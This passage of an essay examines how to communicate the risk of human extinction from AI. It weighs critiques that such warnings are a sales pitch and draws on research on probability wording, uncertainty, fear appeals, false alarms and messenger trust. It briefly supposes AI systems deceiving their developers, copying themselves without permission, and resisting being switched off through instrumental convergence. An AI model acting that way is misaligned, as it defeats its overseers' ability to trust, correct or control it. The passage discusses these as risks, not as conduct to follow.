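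Some people worry about how warnings of AI risk affect listeners. The engineer Bryan Cantrill once caused unjustified panic among less technical people, and he now warns other technologists against doing the same (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a "realistic, pragmatic" discussion of risk, although Lawfare notes that his company's soaring value may affect his analysis. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei presents himself as the sensible middle while dismissing people who speak too plainly. People who disagree about the risk will also disagree about which description of it is sober, so adopting a sober tone doesn't settle the dispute.

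### The case that extinction talk serves the companies

A third group of critics thinks that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering share offerings worth about a trillion dollars. Investors who hear that a technology could end civilisation may conclude that it can certainly do office work. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that those giving the warnings can be sincere and the risks real. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, also calls fear the ultimate sales pitch. In April she wrote that executives had moved from warning about extinction to warning about jobs, but by September extinction was back in the headlines.

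According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, critics also say that apocalyptic warnings distract people from present harms, although Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on readers. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

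Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that companies that believe their products could destroy humanity should stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders. He compares them to a car maker that announces its trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less careful car makers exist.

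Companies would reply that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Newport finds that excuse absurd, but it means a company could believe its own warnings and carry on without being cynical. His alternative also has a drawback. A reader commented on his post that fossil fuel companies once knew their products were dangerous and hid it. If AI companies employ people who expect a catastrophe, the public is probably better off knowing.

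The theory that extinction warnings are a sales pitch also lacks direct evidence. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so if the warnings are a pitch, they are aimed more at investors than at customers. Researchers could test this by showing a warning to a random half of a group of investors and asking all of them what they would pay for shares. The theory explains little about warnings from university researchers with no shares to sell, though they may have other reasons to want attention.

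### How much of the advice comes from work on AI

Speakers on every side have to choose their words, figures and examples, but most of the evidence that could guide them is about other hazards.

| Advice | Where researchers have tested it | Tested on AI extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Put a number next to words such as "unlikely" | Climate reports | No |
| State uncertainty as a range | Official statistics, climate change | No |
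| Say what people can do about the threat | Health | Not separately from the threat |
| Avoid alarms that may prove false | Weather | No |
| Start from what listeners already believe | Radon, nuclear power in spacecraft | No |
| Choose a messenger the audience trusts | Many subjects | Partly, in focus groups and small studies |
| Describe a real incident | AI | Partly, in focus groups |

Research on AI warnings often concerns smaller risks than extinction. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for example, compared a generic disclaimer about chatbots' health advice with messages that named particular risks or explained their causes. The same design would suit warnings about extinction, because critics often complain that speakers don't explain how AI would kill anyone.

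### Numbers, words and comparisons

Words such as "unlikely" can mean very different probabilities in different contexts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for chances of up to 33%, while European medicine leaflets call a side effect "very common" if it affects at least 10% of patients, so either term could describe an 11% chance. David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and found that readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentences gave numbers beside the words. Researchers who want to call extinction unlikely can likewise include the probability they have in mind.

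Health advisers often recommend frequencies, such as "10 out of every 100 patients", because they help people work out what a test result means. But frequencies can be more alarming than percentages. In a study by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused. When they read that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The first wording probably made them picture the attacks.

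Stating the risk of AI extinction as a frequency would mean saying something like "10 of every 100 worlds like ours". People would picture ten dead planets but learn nothing more, because nobody has 100 worlds to count. For a chance as large as 10%, "1 in 10" is a safer format to use alongside the percentage. For much smaller chances, researchers have reason to show both formats, because people's answers differed 750,000-fold depending on whether they gave them as percentages or as "1 in X" chances.

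A speaker who gives a percentage should also say what it refers to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant, and many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Someone who hears of "a 10% risk from AI" could similarly think that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends saying that a harm has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of being avoided, because the second wording may encourage people to take risks. This advice suits researchers who want to encourage caution, but those who mainly want to inform can give both figures, since they express the same estimate.

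Comparing one risk to another makes a number vivid, but it can also lead readers to assume that the risks are alike in other ways. On 9 September 2026, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison shows how high 10% is for something that people are building on purpose. It also suggests that the figure is based on crash records, and that worried people could avoid the risk by not flying.

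Researchers have little firm evidence about which comparisons people accept. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual that told managers of chemical plants which comparisons to use and warned them against comparing a plant's emissions with unrelated dangers such as driving. When Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the advice two years later, people's ratings did not match the manual's ranking. Comparing estimates from the same people at least avoids mixing recorded data with guesses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war, so a speaker could say that this group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100.

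### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Researchers sometimes hide their doubts because they fear losing the public's trust. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with the number given alone, with a range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had little effect on trust in the people who produced it. The statement in words lowered trust more than the range did.

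Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that admitting uncertainty can sometimes make scientists more convincing. Americans who read a prediction of sea-level rise accepted it more readily when scientists added a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists also said that storms made the full consequences impossible to predict.

These results may not carry over to AI extinction, where the uncertainty comes mostly from experts disagreeing with each other. The range around an unemployment figure comes from sampling, and statisticians agree on how to calculate it. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed studies of uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges were usually harmless or helpful, but that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, such as making the science seem less credible. A speaker who says that estimates run from below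 0.01% to above 99% should expect some listeners to be less convinced.

Losing some trust can be the right outcome. Claudia Schneider and colleagues found that people trusted a claim about eye protection and COVID-19 less if they learned that the evidence was low-quality. If listeners trust "10%" less after learning that it is one person's guess, they have understood it better. A speaker who wants only to persuade would have a reason to leave that out, so the aims of informing and persuading conflict here.

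In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single figure with three that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one showing a star and two blank. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and ignorance is 3/6 because three sides are hidden. The plausibility of a star is 1 minus the evidence against it, or 4/6.

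Two researchers who both say 10% could mean very different things:

| Researcher | Evidence for extinction | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability: for ÷ (for + against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 10% |

Researcher A is confident that extinction is unlikely. Researcher B has almost no idea, and on her evidence extinction is 99.1% plausible. Policymakers might want more research after hearing B than after hearing A. The scheme would be hard to explain on television, where "99.1% plausible" would almost certainly become "99% likely". Lohn's simpler suggestion is to ask experts two extra questions that a speaker could answer without arithmetic: how strong is the evidence for the outcome, and how strong is the evidence against it?

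### Fear and what people can do with it

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat to change people's attitudes or behaviour, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Many campaigns add a message about efficacy, the belief that something can be done about the threat and that one can help to do it. The Extended Parallel Process Model, a leading theory, predicts that frightened people will deal with the danger if they have high efficacy, but with their fear if they have low efficacy. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people dealing with their fear may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

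The largest review of fear appeals is a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), which pooled 248 samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants in all. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The average was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't. Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people need to take only once. The team found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

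Gerjo Kok and colleagues dispute the conclusion that fear changes people's behaviour. They argue, according to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, that a threat leads to the desired behaviour only when people feel able to act, and that studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets didn't account for this. Several other researchers replied that Kok's team had read the literature one-sidedly. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back decades, at least to the work of Kenneth Higbee, so another review is unlikely to settle it.

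Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found that road safety messages frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on how they drove. Researchers who warn about AI should therefore be careful about assuming that people who become more concerned will act differently.

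Health campaigns can also tell people how to lower their own risk, such as by quitting smoking. Nothing that Dana, the bus driver, does on her own will protect her from extinction. She can vote or write to her representative, but that helps only if many others do the same and the resulting policy works. And while a health campaign can honestly promise that a vaccine lowers the risk of disease, a speaker on AI can't be as firm about a treaty or a testing law, because experts disagree about whether such measures would work.

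Nuclear war is a closer comparison than smoking. In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how people reacted to that threat and found that most thought little about it and did nothing, while those who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to believe that citizens could influence the outcome. This supports the advice to tell people how they can make a difference, though campaigning may have convinced the activists that they had influence.

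Coxon's resignation post is an example of a warning that gives people no effective way to respond. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that the post named no project to shut down and no law to pass. A friend of hers, an arts reporter, asked what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini thought the post would create more anxiety than change. The post's critics also reacted much as the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach would have predicted in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they described, which include avoiding the subject and attacking the person who raises it.

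The Engagious focus groups heard a fuller message, which began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face and then to possible catastrophes, and ended with specific policies. This order partly answers Soares's objection to talking about lesser harms, because they were used to introduce extinction rather than replace it. But Engagious never compared this message with one that left out the policies. To find out what the policies add, researchers would have to assign people at random to hear the threat alone, the policies alone, both or neither.

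### Warnings that don't come true

People who hear repeated false alarms may start to ignore warnings. The best evidence comes from studies of weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared areas of the United States and found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected where the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated before a later hurricane.

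Stating a probability may reduce the effect of false alarms. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to protect roads against frost, using advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made them somewhat less willing to follow the advice. Participants who also saw the probability of frost made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Gold's advice to leave out the number could therefore have a drawback, because people can easily remember a warning with no probability as a prediction.

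A weather forecaster who gives too many false alarms can win back trust when a storm arrives. A correct prediction of extinction can't earn trust this way because no one would survive to see it confirmed, so the public will only ever see extinction warnings that haven't come true. Researchers can build a track record only by predicting events that people could observe before then, such as an AI system deceiving its developers or copying itself without permission. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, similarly advises forecasters to say which observations would change their minds.

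He also worries that people who repeat Coxon's warning will keep the date and drop the word "could". An editor can prevent that by keeping "could" in the headline. Speakers who will need the public's trust later also have to earn it early. *VigiFlood* (2020), a study of how residents respond to flood warnings, cites advice that officials should build trust well before a crisis and avoid promising what they can't deliver.

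### Who should give the warning

AI company leaders are poor messengers for most Americans. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% trusted them some or a lot, while 74% had little or no trust in them (45% had none). Scientists are trusted much more: in October 2024, Pew found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. The questions differ, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points.

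The public may not extend this confidence to AI researchers. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, partly because of worries about unintended consequences. Confidence in scientists also differs by party. It was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans in the Pew survey, so a scientist who speaks about the risk might widen the partisan gap in concern that opened by 2026.

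People usually believe a speaker more when he argues against his own interests. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. A chief executive who warns that his product could kill everyone should benefit from the same effect, unless listeners think the warning helps him sell it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see the warning as either hypocrisy or marketing.

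Many employees of AI companies own shares, so the public may suspect that their warnings are self-interested. Independent researchers avoid that suspicion but know less about unreleased systems. Speakers can address the suspicion by stating their interests. Davila Montenegro advises editors to disclose those interests too, without treating them as proof that a warning is insincere.

### Starting from what listeners believe

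Experts often explain what they find important and miss what confuses everyone else. In the 1990s Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental-models approach to avoid this. Researchers first draw a diagram of what experts think causes the harm and what could prevent it. They then interview members of the public, using open questions to avoid suggesting answers, and run a survey to find out how common each belief is. They write a message only after these steps, then test it on new readers and revise it.

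Some people in the radon interviews thought the gas contaminated a house permanently, as they imagined other radioactive materials would. Radon decays within days, so keeping new gas out solves the problem. Someone who didn't know this might see no point in testing her house. Readers were better at drawing correct conclusions from brochures that addressed such beliefs than from the Environmental Protection Agency's brochure.

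Interviewers who ask about AI extinction might find that many people picture hostile robots. A speaker could then explain that the argument doesn't require a body or malice, and would save time by skipping what people already know. Researchers could correct mistakes about radon because experts agreed on the physics, but experts disagree about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Researchers would need an expert diagram for each camp, and a listener who thinks that people can always switch a machine off may hold a view that some experts share.

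Even experts may not know every part of the argument. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the argument that AI would resist being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Rewriting "a 10% chance within ten years"

Suppose a speaker says: "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years." If the risk is the same every year, humanity has to survive ten equal risks in a row, and its chance of surviving all ten is 90%. The yearly risk is then:

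1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05%

If the chance of extinction were 10% per decade, it would be about 1% per year and 27% over 30 years (1 − 0.90³). All three figures describe the same risk, but it sounds worse over a longer period. A speaker can therefore make a risk sound larger or smaller by choosing the period.

Hubinger also doesn't seem to believe that the risk is constant. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that he considers current risks low. If the whole 10% fell evenly on the last five years of the period, the yearly risk would be zero until then and about 2.1% in each of those five years.

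Maxwell's summary also includes the condition that the danger arises without proper safeguards, which could change the meaning of the number. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build an uncontrolled superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her overall estimate is 10%, but her estimate if they build it is 20%. She has to say which she means. The version below treats Hubinger's figure as an overall estimate, which is how he seems to have given it.

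> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. This is his judgement, not a calculation from past events. He thinks today's AI poses little risk, but worries that companies will build far more capable systems without proper safeguards. Geoffrey Hinton has called the figure "not unreasonable". Many others think it is much too high. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less. If Hubinger is right about the cause, companies could lower the risk by waiting to build such systems until they can control them. Experts disagree about whether governments could make them wait.

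The tournament figures are from 2022, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so a speaker should replace them when a newer survey covers the same question. They also cover more than 70 years, so the disagreement with Hubinger is larger than it looks. Hinton's comment comes from a television interview that Ball describes. Ball would probably not be satisfied, because he objects more to how the industry frames the debate than to the number.

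The rewrite is more than a hundred words long, and a journalist with room for one sentence would cut most of it. People who passed on Hubinger's original reply left out its most reassuring part. A speaker can guard against this by putting the qualifications in the same sentence as the number: "My own guess is more than 10% within ten years, mainly because we might build systems we can't control, and many experts think that's far too high." An editor could still make the guess sound like a measurement, but only by cutting part of the sentence.

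There is no evidence yet for any of these versions. Researchers could randomly show people the original sentence, the long rewrite, the short one, or a warning with no number, as Gold recommends. They could then ask participants whose estimate it was, whether other experts agree, how likely extinction is and which policies they support, and repeat the questions a month later. The first two questions have correct answers, so they would measure how well each version informs people, separately from how much it frightens them.
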